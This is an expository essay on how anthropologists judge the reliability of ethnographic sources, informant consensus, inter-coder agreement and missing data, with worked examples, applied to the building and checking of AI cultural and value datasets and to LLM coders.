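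An obvious explanation for the witchcraft result is that people don't discuss witchcraft with someone who has just arrived, but there is another. Carol Ember, Melvin Ember and Peter Peregrine, in their chapter of Bernard and Gravlee's *Handbook of Methods in Cultural Anthropology* (2015), point out that short stays may be more common in complex societies. If those societies also have fewer witchcraft beliefs, ethnographers who stayed briefly may have reported accurately. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare long and short stays in societies of similar complexity.

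Later researchers tested many such factors, and Ember and colleagues say that hardly any explained a correlation between two traits, although they point to two studies from the 1970s as exceptions. This rarity makes sense statistically, because random mistakes usually weaken a correlation, and even a consistent bias will seldom create one unless it affects both traits.

That is less reassuring for AI developers, who often use entries one at a time. If ethnographers who stayed only briefly missed witchcraft in ten societies, a model that learned from those ten entries would repeat the mistake.

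Ember and colleagues also object to the effort of scoring every source on a long list of features that probably don't matter. They would test such a feature only if they had reason to expect it to cause bias, and otherwise prefer to give each answer a quality code. Suppose a coder wants to know how common it is for men to have several wives. A household survey finding that 15% of married men have more than one wife would get the highest code. A remark that the typical man has one wife would get a middle code, and a statement that men aspire to several wives would get the lowest, because it describes an ideal. The researcher can then repeat the analysis without the weakest answers.

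Watts, Jackson and Arnison put more emphasis on information about the sources themselves. They advise database builders to code facts about each source and use them to find and adjust for biases. This is compatible with using quality codes, which record how well a passage answers the question. Facts about the source can reveal a bias that nobody suspected when the coding began. An AI dataset could store both with little extra work if developers collected the facts when annotators signed up.

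Developers would need to count annotators as well as labels. Janda's project applied Naroll's approach to writings on political parties, including 34 documents on Guinea. The most common entry for field research was "more than one year in country", with ten documents, but this largely reflected the work of one man, Victor DuBois. Most of the authors seemed to have spent little time in Guinea. Ten thousand labels from a country could similarly come mostly from a handful of very active annotators.

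### Scoring the informants

The cultural consensus model evaluates informants by their answers instead of their circumstances. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, cite the Samoan dispute as one reason anthropologists need a more objective way to decide what a group believes. Their model works like marking an exam without an answer key. If the questions have right answers, people who know them tend to agree, while those who guess agree only by chance.

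Each informant has a competence, D, which is the probability of knowing the group's answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses. For true-or-false questions, the reasoning is as follows:

1. Two informants both know the answer with probability D₁ × D₂, and then they always match.
2. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time.
3. The share of questions on which they match, m, is therefore D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2.
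4. Rearranging gives D₁D₂ = 2m − 1.

Two informants give only the product of their competences, but three informants give three products, which are enough to calculate each person's competence, D. Suppose Ana matches Ben on 72.5% of the questions and Carla also on 72.5%, while Ben and Carla match on 62.5%. The products are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.25. Ana's competence squared is 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.25, or 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben and Carla each have a competence of 0.5. With more informants, there is rarely a set of competences that gives every product exactly, so a computer finds the set that fits most closely.

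The model then weights each person's answer by the natural logarithm of the odds that the person is right, counting lucky guesses. Those odds are (1 + D)/(1 − D). Ana is right 95% of the time, so her odds are 19 to 1 and her weight is 2.94. Ben and Carla are each right 75% of the time, so each has odds of 3 to 1 and a weight of 1.10.

Now suppose Ana says that wedding guests should bring money, and Ben and Carla say they shouldn't. A majority vote would go against Ana, but in the model her answer has a weight of 2.94 and theirs have a combined weight of 2.20. The probability that she is right is 19 / (19 + 3 × 3), or 0.68. If a fourth informant as competent as Ben agreed with him, the majority's answer would be more probable than Ana's.

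Errors in estimating competence can also change the result. If Ana's true competence were 0.8, her odds would be 9 to 1, and the vote would be a tie. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) warns that the model will estimate different competences even for equally competent people, sometimes by a wide margin. It provides a test for whether the differences are real. A developer would be wise to run this test before letting one annotator overrule two, because the majority vote is the right rule if everyone is equally competent.

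Romney and colleagues checked the model by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false statements of general knowledge with known answers. The competences they calculated from matches between the students' answers alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the model got 39 of the 40 answers right. The exception was a statement that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus, which most of the students wrongly believed. With only four students, two of whom knew very little, the model still got 37 right.

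Romney and colleagues calculated that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling any given question correctly at 99% confidence. Needing so few informants could appeal to anyone who pays annotators, but the calculation assumes that a correct answer exists.

### When there is no single answer

The model assumes that everyone in the sample shares one set of right answers, that they answer independently, and that all the questions are equally difficult. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that violating the last assumption does little harm.

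Researchers use factor analysis to test the assumption that all informants share one set of answers. The analysis looks for the patterns behind the matches between informants. Each pattern, or factor, has an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If the assumption holds, the first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second (a common rule is at least three times), and no informant's estimated competence should be negative.

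Romney and colleagues applied the check to data from a town in Guatemala, where informants sorted 27 illnesses by whether they were contagious, then by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicine. Many writers had treated the hot-cold distinction as a shared belief across Latin America. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, and all 24 informants called measles contagious. For hot and cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. Romney and colleagues then analyzed the 12 informants with positive scores separately, in case they formed a subculture, but they didn't share one set of answers either.

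A majority vote would have hidden all of this. On measles, 13 of the 23 informants chose hot medicine, so a dataset built by voting would record "hot" as the local belief. Repeated for every illness, voting would produce a complete table of rules that the town didn't share.

In *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, Aunger (1999) doubts that the model can identify a culture's beliefs even when the data pass the check. He had interviewed 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about which foods they avoided. When he reran the analysis, changing who was in the sample, which questions he included and how he coded the answers, the supposed consensus changed substantially. Random samples from one ethnic group differed almost as much as samples from different groups, and he could fairly easily construct a sample that failed the check.

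Aunger admits in a note that some of these manipulations broke with normal practice. Part of his complaint also applies to any survey, since removing the youngest people can shift an average. But a survey normally reports a spread of answers, while the consensus model picks one answer and may attach a very high probability to it. That probability accounts for informants guessing but not for the researcher asking the wrong people.

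His second objection is that agreement doesn't prove that people learned a belief from one another. In one study he cites, Americans sorted foods into hot and cold about as consistently as people who had a traditional system for doing so. The Americans had no such system and seem to have relied on a food's spiciness or serving temperature. In Guatemala, by contrast, people had presumably learned the hot-cold idea from others but disagreed on how to apply it.

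People can even agree about something that isn't there. Bernard and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stopped customers leaving restaurants and asked what the waiters and waitresses had been wearing. The customers agreed much more about the waiters than about the waitresses, although none of the restaurants had waiters. They were presumably describing the same stereotype, but their agreement would have earned them high scores under the consensus model.

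Stereotypes are a greater danger to some datasets than others. Agreement among customers is good evidence of what people in a group expect of a waiter, but worthless as evidence of what waiters in those restaurants wear. The model therefore suits norms better than practices. It also doesn't suit values, because Romney and colleagues say that data on personal preferences need a different kind of model. An annotator can give a wrong answer to "Do people here think guests should bring money?" but not to "Do you think so?"

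### Annotators as representatives of a culture

AlKhamissi and colleagues object to letting a few annotators stand for a whole group. In their view, one annotator's label reflects that person's own relationship with a tradition, not the tradition as a whole. They add that some benchmarks, such as LLM-GLOBE, rarely report their annotators' demographics. Researchers also know little about how the choice of annotators affects what counts as culture in these datasets.

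Recruitment is the most likely source of bias. People who find annotation work online probably have a good internet connection and some free time, and they often know enough English to work in it. In many countries, that means they are young, educated and live in a city. Adding more annotators from the same website won't correct this bias, and they may agree so well that the dataset looks more reliable than it is.

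Naroll's method can detect some of this. Suppose annotators who work in English label arranged marriage unacceptable more often than those who work in the local language. They may be giving the answer they expect a foreign company to want, or they may come from cities where people really disapprove. The witchcraft result has the same ambiguity. To test this, the developer could randomly assign city residents to label the same items in either English or the local language. If the difference disappears, it probably came from where people live.

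A harder problem for the consensus model is telling a careless annotator from one who follows a different norm. For example, eight annotators from a country's majority and two from a minority might judge whether 100 practices are acceptable. If the two communities have opposite norms on 20 of the practices, and every annotator knows their own community's norms perfectly, then annotators will agree with members of their own community on all 100 practices and with members of the other on 80.

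Nobody has made a mistake, but the model gives the eight a competence of almost 1 and the other two about 0.65, as if they had guessed on a third of the items. The eigenvalue check doesn't detect the split, because the communities agree on most things and the first eigenvalue is more than seven times the second. The dataset would record the majority's answer to all 100 questions.

The two low scorers match each other on every item. If their competence were really 0.65, they should match on only (1 + 0.65²)/2, or about 71%, of the items. This suggests that they share a different norm, since careless annotators would disagree with each other as well as with the majority. The fix is then to give the communities separate entries for the 20 practices rather than remove the two annotators. A developer can run the same check on any group of annotators with low scores, provided the group is large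 enough that the pattern is unlikely to be luck.

Agreement can also come from copying. If three annotators paste the questions into the same chatbot, they will match almost perfectly, and the model will treat them as the greatest experts in the sample. The same applies when a developer runs one language model several times and counts each answer as a vote. Both cases violate the assumption of independence. (Like the example of the two communities, this follows from the model's mathematics and is not a published finding about a particular dataset.)

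### Datasets that keep track of who answered

These checks are impossible if a dataset stores only the winning label. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is an early example of a dataset that uses a code to link each rating to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first completed a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies.

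The models rated in PRISM are out of date, but its design is still useful because researchers can check whether older people rated a reply differently from younger ones, or whether two people who gave low scores share a religion. PRISM is much weaker as a record of national cultures. It averages 20 participants per country, but Britain and the United States have far larger samples, so most countries have fewer than 20. Nearly all the conversations were in English. The ratings are also personal preferences, so there is no single right answer for a consensus model to estimate.

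Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons between model replies, but its annotators come from only five countries. With so many comparisons, researchers can look for differences within a country that PRISM's small national samples would miss, although the dataset doesn't cover the other 70 countries in PRISM.

AI researchers also have models similar to the consensus model. MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues released in 2013, assumes that an annotator either knows the correct label or produces one without regard to the item, and it estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement. This helps catch people who click at random. But MACE also assumes that each item has one correct label, so on questions about norms it could, like the consensus model, rate people with minority views as unreliable.

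A method called FLEAD avoids that assumption by training a separate model of each annotator's judgments. AlKhamissi and colleagues say it brings out minority views that a majority vote would suppress, such as differences between religious groups over what is offensive. They also note that the method is limited when datasets hold little information about annotators, and that it leaves out communities without internet access. They want future benchmarks to record annotators' reasons as well as their labels. In the example of the two communities, recording reasons might settle the matter sooner than any calculation, since the two annotators could explain that their families do things differently.

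## Agreement between coders, human and machine

A coder can misread an ethnographer's account even if the ethnographer asked the right people and understood them perfectly. When two coders disagree about the same paragraph, either one of them is wrong or the paragraph is unclear, whereas two informants who disagree about a norm may both be right, since their families may do things differently. Anthropologists therefore like to have at least two people code the same material, and they take agreement as a sign of quality. In many AI value datasets the coder is now a language model, sometimes with another model checking its output, and developers report much the same kind of agreement figures.

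### Maize and moral gods

How well coders agree depends a good deal on how much they have to infer. Whether a people grows maize is a low-inference variable, because an ethnographer who saw maize fields will usually mention them and any careful reader can find the sentence. Slingerland and colleagues put irrigation and bronze weapons in the same class. Belief in a high god who cares about human morality is a high-inference variable, because the coder has to decide what makes a god "high" and whether punishing people for skipping a sacrifice counts as caring about morality.

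Douglas White, who built the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample with Murdock, later compared how four separate teams had coded a high-inference variable for that sample, the closeness of fathers to their young children. In *Reliability in Comparative and Ethnographic Observations*, White (1990) reports that the correlations between teams ranged from 0.07 to 0.41 and averaged 0.26. The teams hadn't asked quite the same question. One coded closeness, for example, and another coded who had authority over the children. Only one team reported how well its own coders agreed, and their correlation was 0.70. Coders who train together and talk regularly can agree with each other much better than they agree with coders on other teams.

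Slingerland and colleagues suggest replacing some high-inference questions with more explicit ones, such as asking about mortuary practices instead of belief in an immaterial soul. Coders will agree more, but they will be measuring something else, since people can bury their dead with great care without believing in an immaterial soul.

### Assistants, experts and the Shang high god

Trained assistants generally agree with each other more than experts do, and they leave fewer gaps in the data. Slingerland and colleagues compare two databases of grammar. Experts coded the features that interested them for the World Atlas of Language Structures, and the average language there has data for 18% of the features. In Grambank, where assistants fill in a questionnaire and a specialist settles the doubtful cases, the average is 69%. Experts know the sources far better, but they are hard to recruit,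 and some have a pet theory that makes them less accurate than a good assistant.

An assistant coding the religion of the Shang dynasty, which ruled part of northern China from about 1600 to 1046 BCE, can miss a dispute among scholars. The evidence includes inscriptions on bones that diviners used to question the spirits. Many scholars read the word *Di* in these inscriptions as the name of a supreme god, but others, notably Robert Eno, have questioned whether the Shang had a high god.

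Suppose two assistants read the same standard history, find Di described as the high god, and both enter "yes". They agree, but the table doesn't show that scholars dispute this. Replacing them with one expert wouldn't help much, because a sceptic's "no" would also hide the dispute. The Database of Religious History lets several experts answer the same question and allows "field doesn't know" as an answer. A language model that has learned mostly from standard histories is probably in the same position as the assistants, though this is an inference.

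### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two coders code the same way, but this can be high even when they agree on little of interest. Suppose two coders read 200 descriptions of rituals and record whether people dance in unison. Each marks it as present in 30, or 15%.

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 19 | 11 |
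| Coder A: absent | 11 | 159 |

The coders agreed on whether 178 of the 200 texts (89%) described dancing in unison. Most of that agreement came from the 159 texts in which no coder saw it. At least one coder saw it in the other 41, and they agreed on fewer than half of those.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

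If both coders had marked the feature present in a random 15% of the texts, they would have agreed on 74.5% of the texts by chance (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85). Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.57. If the feature had been present in half the texts, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 89% would have given a kappa of 0.78. A coder who wrote "absent" every time without reading the texts would agree with Coder A on 85% of them and get a kappa of zero.

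### When coders share a mistake

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for errors the coders share. Suppose dancing in unison occurs in 60 of the 200 texts, and both coders miss the same 30 because the ethnographer wrote "they moved as one" instead of "they danced". If they code the rest correctly, kappa is a perfect 1 even though half the cases are missing.

White found signs that coders' expectations had affected the codes for fathers. One team had marked which of its codes rested on weak inference, and those codes were more likely to describe a distant father. White suspects that the team's coders assumed mothers normally do the caring. Another team seems to have guessed that a father who was close to his children also had authority over them. Its codes were unrelated to a third team's where the sources were clear (a correlation of 0.03), but tended to contradict them where coders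 had to infer (−0.54). These correlations are uncertain because the two teams had only 27 societies in common. Still, two coders on the same team who shared an idea of a normal family could have agreed closely on such guesses.

Adding coders helps only if they make different mistakes. Three coders who are each wrong 20% of the time will all be wrong in 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 20% if they make the same errors.

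### Seven models and 567 rituals

*A step-by-step method for cultural annotation by LLMs* (Dubourg, Thouzeau and Baumard, 2024) proposed that language models could do this kind of coding. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 567 excerpts from the Human Relations Area Files describing rituals in 73 cultures. Seven models coded 121 features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral and whether people sang. Two of the models were very small, Qwen 3 (4B) and Llama 3.2 (3B). The others were GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar. Sonar, which can search the web, received only the names of the ritual, culture and source, so its results don't show how well it codes a text.

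Goodall and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "present" codes that are right, and recall is the share of present features that it finds. If a feature is present in 30 texts and a model codes it as present in 60, 20 of them correctly, the model's precision is 20/60 and its recall is 20/30. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.44 here and 1 for a perfect coder.

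On the main set of 115 features, mean F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS scored highest, when Goodall and colleagues had them code related features together ten times and kept the most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39 and GPT-5 Nano 0.37 without repeated runs, which would have cost too much.

A single expert coded all but two of the 115 features, so when a model's answer was marked wrong, it may have differed from that expert's judgment without contradicting the text. Nobody knows how a second anthropologist would have scored.

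For the other six features, which involve people moving or making sounds in unison, two people coded every ritual. They agreed on 89% of codes on average, with a mean kappa of 0.57. Kappa was 0.92 for singing but only 0.25 for movements other than marching or dancing. The best model's F1 on these six features was 0.54. In the invented example above, which matches the coders' averages but doesn't reconstruct their data, Coder B's F1 would be 0.63 with Coder A's codes as the answer key. The best model was therefore probably somewhat worse than a second person, but by less than the headline scores suggest.

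People and models also tended to make opposite mistakes. The human coders rarely reported a feature that wasn't there (4% of the time on average) but missed about half of the features that were. Most of the models over-reported, and Llama 3.2 marked nearly everything as present. The models agreed with each other (mean kappa 0.23) much less than the people did. A vote among the models would cancel some of their errors, but it would probably still lean towards "present".

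Longer excerpts made the over-reporting worse. An increase of one standard deviation in length (on a logarithmic scale) cut a model's odds of correctly leaving out an absent feature by 42%, and raised its odds of catching a present one by only 8%. The models also had the most trouble with high-inference variables, as people do. The better models scored above 0.60 on what a ritual was for and on movements such as dancing, but all scored below 0.30 on psychological discomfort and emotional arousal. The odds of detecting a feature were 90% lower when it had several levels instead of a yes or no.

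Goodall and colleagues also tested whether a model's consistency predicted its accuracy. When all ten repetitions gave the same answer, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 68% when no more than half agreed. Consistency may therefore help to identify doubtful codes, but a coder who always answered "absent" would have done slightly better than 81%, because about 84% of the correct codes in the dataset were "absent".

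### Newer models and better codebooks

All seven models are now old, and Goodall and colleagues gave them only a short definition of each feature, without a detailed codebook or worked examples. There is some evidence that the lack of detail mattered. In *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, Syme, Motos and Placek (2026) used GPT-4, an even older model, to code ritual fasting in 56 societies from the same archive. GPT-4 matched or outperformed human coders on well-defined variables and exposed things they had systematically left out. The researchers then used the disagreements to improve their definitions. The narrower topic and clearer variables probably explain more of the difference between the two studies than the choice of model.

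Newer models do well on other kinds of text. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI coded 198 chat transcripts and agreed with the author's labels at kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. With a set of rules written before the codebook, the same models reached only 0.68 to 0.81. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, found that models' codes differed from research assistants' codes no more than the assistants' codes differed from the original ones. On humanitarian interviews, the top models in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) agreed with two experts' settled codes 87 to 93% of the time, though percent agreement can overstate a coder's reliability when most features are absent.

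*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reports that the best cheap models agree with the reference labels on 97 to 99% of short posts about academic research. Although this is the most striking figure, it means the least because a post received a label only if three other models all agreed on it. The author checked the labels, but the selection had already removed the posts that models tend to disagree on.

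With a good codebook, then, current models can code short modern texts about as well as trained people. None of these newer tests used ethnographies, so we don't know how well the same models would code a description of a ritual as long as the longest excerpt Goodall and colleagues used, which was nine thousand words.

### Norms that models extract

AI developers gave models this job well before anyone had such results. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, built a dataset of statements about cultures from social media in five main steps:

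1. They collected 34,000 TikTok posts and 720,000 English comments, using hashtags for culture shock and cultural difference.
2. A small classifier, 79% accurate in a test, picked out the comments that were about culture.
3. Llama-2-70B filled in a form for each one, with fields such as the cultural group, the setting and what people do. On 240 test examples, it got 82% of the fields right.
4. Software grouped similar forms and dropped groups of fewer than five, and another model, Mixtral, wrote a summary of each remaining group.
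5. Each summary received an agreement level, meaning the share of its comments that agreed with the practice or view described.

This produced about 12,000 summaries covering 730 cultural groups. Shi and colleagues made another 11,000 from Reddit.

If the errors in step 3 were independent, a form with five completed fields would be entirely right only about 37% of the time (0.82⁵). Grouping at least five comments should remove many of the random errors, but not errors shared across the comments. If Llama took a running joke about some country literally, it would do so in all five comments, and the summary would report the joke as a custom with strong support.

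Four people then checked 200 of the summaries, with a kappa of 0.8, and judged 93% of the TikTok ones "traceable", meaning they could find something related online. Shi and colleagues reasonably chose this test over factual accuracy because people's own stories are hard to fact-check. The kappa therefore measures agreement about whether a claim is in circulation, not whether it is true.

Some later datasets rely even more on models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, trained a model to state the norms that apply in a situation, so that another model can take them into account when it answers. Their final training set covers 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, about five each, taken from NormAd and another collection by way of a third dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote scenarios in which people follow or break each norm, along with the answers used to train the new model,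 and reviewed the results. When it reviewed accepted examples again, its judgments matched those of the first review 97 to 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions shared within one model family can survive such a review. They also tested their system on CultureBank scenarios that Claude had filtered for relevance with no human check.

*CultureForest* (2026) uses norms from the Cultural Atlas, the reference site behind NormAd, for 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions. A norm counted as strict if three models all answered that it is never acceptable to break it. GPT-4.1 then wrote the questions and answer options. Three people judged whether each option satisfied or violated its norms, and their agreement was extremely high (0.97 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders). But they were told to go by the norm as written and ignore their own knowledge,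 so the figure shows only that the options fit the norms. Agreement would be just as high if the Cultural Atlas were wrong about a country, or if the three models were wrong about how strict a norm is.

### What a double-coded sample can correct

No developer can afford to have people code everything twice, so they usually have people code a sample independently and compare those codes with the model's. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to women in abusive relationships, used this approach. Native speakers of nine languages coded about 15% of the responses without seeing each other's codes, and the sample deliberately included extra cases of the rare categories. The automated codes matched the human consensus at a kappa of 0.91 for the overall outcome but only 0.65 for whether a reply countered self-blame, a difference that a single average would have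 hidden.

A sample like this can reveal that a model consistently defines a category differently from the human coders. In *Introducing HALC* (2025), the model often coded general talk about national values or border security as migration, which the human coders had defined more narrowly. A researcher who sees this can rewrite the definition and run the model again.

Researchers can also use a hand-coded sample to correct a model's totals. Suppose the sample shows that the model catches 90% of the texts that contain some norm and wrongly marks 20% of the texts that don't. If the model marks 34% of the full collection, and its error rates are the same there, then 20% of the texts contain the norm. The model would correctly mark 90% of those texts, or 18% of the collection, and wrongly mark 20% of the rest, or another 16%.

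true share = (share marked − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This gives (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 20%. A researcher can use that figure to estimate how common the norm is. But nearly half of the marked texts are still wrong, and the formula doesn't identify which ones. This is a serious limitation for a value dataset because a model may learn from each entry separately.

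The correction also assumes that the model errs equally often for every group. The 200 summaries that people checked for CultureBank can't have included most of its 730 cultural groups, so they are little help in judging whether the entries for Samoans are worse than those for Germans. Even for a whole collection, 200 texts may be too few. If a norm is present in 15% of them, recall is estimated from only 30 texts, and when measured recall is 80%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. Oversampling the rare cases narrows this range.

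People also have to code before they see the model's answer. In *ScopeBench* (2026), reviewers see a norm already labeled "universal" or "culturally specific" and say whether the label is reasonable. Many labels are reasonable enough to pass, so this is a much easier test than having people choose a label themselves and checking whether it matches. Zhang and colleagues' human evaluation was better because two people scored 200 answers for whether they contained the right norm before seeing the judge model's decisions. The comparison showed that the judge model scored one system too high, giving it 64% where people gave it 55%.

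Checking finished entries also can't reveal what is missing. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), two students from each of six countries judged whether model-generated norms were representative, and agreed at 0.9 or above. This measures something like precision. To measure recall, the students would have had to list norms for their country before seeing the model's list. In ethnographic coding, people can reread the excerpt to look for what the model overlooked, but norms generated from scratch have no excerpt.

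Where there is a text, the opposite error patterns that Goodall and colleagues found suggest a way to divide the work. A model that over-reports could mark every passage that might contain a feature, and people, who miss a lot but seldom invent things, could throw out the false alarms. A second model could help decide which passages need the most attention. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), accuracy averaged only 0.60 where two AI coders disagreed or one could not decide. People would still have to check some of the codes on which the models agreed, since that is where any shared errors would be. (This arrangement is an inference from the error rates, and none of these studies tested it.)

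Agreement between people is sometimes too low to serve as a standard for correcting other coders. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), native speakers of English, French and Chinese judged whether cultural details in stories were relevant to their own background, and agreed with each other at a kappa of just 0.38. They were closer to informants than to coders, so some of that disagreement may reflect real variation in the groups rather than mistakes. If a developer settles each case by discussion and keeps only the final code, a model marked wrong may have given the same answer as the people who were overruled. Keeping both human codes takes almost no effort and lets later users see which entries people disagreed about.

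## Missing information and recorded absence

Ethnographers write mostly about what people do and seldom list what they don't do. Suppose a coder reads a whole book and finds no mention of gods who punish cheats. The people may have no such gods, or the author may never have asked. If the coder enters "absent" in both cases, people who use the dataset can't tell them apart.

A gap can arise in several ways. The examples here are invented, except for the Shang.

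| Situation | Example | What could change the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be absent | An ethnographer who studied the religion closely writes that the gods ignore how people treat one another | Evidence that the ethnographer was wrong |
| Not reported | The only source is a trader's account of harbours and prices | Any source that covers religion |
| Disputed | Scholars disagree about whether the Shang had a high god | New evidence, or an argument that persuades one side |
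| Not applicable | The question is whether gods punish people after death, and these people believe that death is the end | Nothing, unless the question changes |

The Database of Religious History keeps most of these apart. Slingerland and colleagues list four possible answers to a question such as whether a supreme high god is present: "Yes", "No", "Field doesn't know" and "I don't know". As the wording implies, "No" is a claim about the religion, while the last two are about the state of knowledge. An editor can follow up an "I don't know" by asking another specialist, but a "Field doesn't know" can't be resolved without new evidence.

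Disputes between scholars appear as conflicting entries, as when two scholars' entries on the Shang high god contradict Eno's. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, suggest that an analyst could enter the majority view, or a weight of about two thirds. None of the four answers fits a question that doesn't apply, so a codebook has to either tell coders to skip the question or provide another code for it.

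### Moralizing gods and large societies

Some researchers argue that belief in gods who punish people for wronging one another helped large societies form, because strangers who fear such gods have a reason to deal honestly. If this theory, the Big Gods hypothesis, is right, societies should grow faster after the belief appears.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues tested it in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019), using Seshat's data on 414 societies over 10,000 years. They combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into one score for social complexity, which runs from 0 for Illinois in about 400 BCE to 1 for China in about 1900. They counted moralizing gods as present if people believed in a supreme god who enforces morality, or in any supernatural punishment for unfairness, broken agreements or disloyalty to the group.

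Twelve of Seshat's regions had complexity scores from both before and after the first evidence of such beliefs. Complexity there grew over five times faster before that evidence than after it. In ten of the regions, the beliefs appeared within a century of the score passing 0.6, which corresponds to roughly a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods usually follow large societies and were not needed to create them, though belief in these gods may have helped hold such societies together.

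Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, examined the data and code behind this result. (Six of them worked on the Database of Religious History, which they declared as a competing interest.) Whitehouse and colleagues had sampled each region once a century, giving 801 observations. For 490 of these, or 61%, Seshat's coders had entered "unknown" or "suspected unknown" for moralizing gods. The analysis treated all 490 as absences.

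| Seshat's code for moralizing gods | Observations | Treatment in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 299 | Present |
| Absent | 12 | Absent |
| Unknown | 490 | Absent |

Beheim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between a value being missing and the analysis treating it as an absence. The counts in the table (the 299 comes from subtraction) are enough to reproduce that figure. When every missing case becomes an absence, the correlation is

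r = √[(missing × present) / (not missing × treated as absent)]

This gives a correlation of √[(490 × 299) / (311 × 502)], or 0.97. It would have been exactly 1 if the databank had contained no known absences. The study of moralizing gods was therefore largely measuring which societies had left a record of their religion.

Whitehouse and colleagues did not report this step in their letter. They treated gaps in the complexity data differently, filling them 20 times with a range of plausible values and averaging the results. For high gods, they used an established set of categories whose lowest category, "absent or not reported", already merges recorded absence with missing information.

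### Why first records come late

The unknown values were not scattered at random. Of the 390 observations with a complexity score below 0.4, only eight had any information about moralizing gods. In the supplement to their article, Beheim and colleagues trace what has to happen before a belief reaches the databank:

1. People come to hold the belief.
2. The belief concerns a kind of wrongdoing that the researchers count. (Whitehouse and colleagues left out several that Seshat also codes, including harm to others and violations of property.)
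3. Somebody writes the belief down in enough detail to code.
4. The text survives, and modern scholars can read it.
5. A coder finds the scholars' account and enters it correctly.

Each step after the first can make the recorded date later than the true one, which Beheim and colleagues call forward bias. It affects estimates of social complexity much less, because archaeologists can infer much about a society's size and organisation from its buildings and coins. A belief would therefore tend to look more recent than a large society even if the two arose together. In Hawai'i, for instance, moralizing gods were first recorded when Europeans who could write about them arrived, although reconstructions from Polynesian ethnography suggest that such beliefs were older.

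Whitehouse and colleagues had considered this problem and pointed out that in nine of the 12 regions, writing appeared an average of 400 years before the first evidence of moralizing gods, so a lack of writing could not be the whole explanation. This is reasonable, but people can keep written accounts of grain and taxes for centuries before anyone writes down what the gods punish.

### Reversing the result

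Beheim and colleagues dated the first appearance of moralizing gods a century earlier in all 12 regions to see how much the dates mattered. The result reversed, with complexity growing faster after the gods appeared than before.

Such a small change could have this effect because of how Seshat's coders had handled conquest. They gave the Deccan region of India the population of an empire that briefly ruled it, so in their data the region has 20,000 people in 400 BCE, 18 million in 300 BCE and 20,000 again in 200 BCE. Moralizing gods appear in the data in the same century as the empire, so the original analysis counts the leap in complexity as growth before the gods. If the gods appear a century earlier, the same leap counts as growth after them.

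Patrick Savage, who co-wrote the letter, objected to this test in a post on Springer Nature Communities, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*. Historians know that conquest or contact with larger neighbours brought these religions to six of the 12 regions. He argued that it makes no sense to suppose that Zoroastrianism was in what is now Pakistan a century before the Persian empire brought it there. In the other six regions, a shift of 100 years reversed none of the results, and it took a shift of 500 years to reverse half of them.

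Savage is right about Zoroastrianism, but the date of the conquest shows only when that religion arrived. Seshat's coders had marked the earlier centuries "unknown", so people there may already have feared punishing gods of their own. When Beheim and colleagues left out all six regions, the rest showed no clear difference in growth before and after the gods appeared. When the gods' appearance was dated 300 years earlier, it came before the growth.

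They also reran the regression that linked moralizing gods to complexity, treating the unknown values in three other ways. They omitted them in one version, filled them with draws from the known values in another, and gave each one an even chance of being present or absent in the third. In every version, moralizing gods were about as likely near the bottom of the complexity scale as they had been at 0.6 in the original regression. By the models' estimates, moralizing gods emerged between 600 and 1,400 years before they were first recorded.

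These results don't establish that the gods came first. Moralizing gods are present in 299 of the 311 known observations (96%), so an analysis that relies on the known values will find them nearly everywhere. If societies with such gods were also more likely to leave a record of their religion, that analysis is biased in the opposite direction from the original. An early version of the critique was titled *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies but serious data concerns remain*. The published title, which attributes the conclusions to the treatment of missing data, fits the evidence better.

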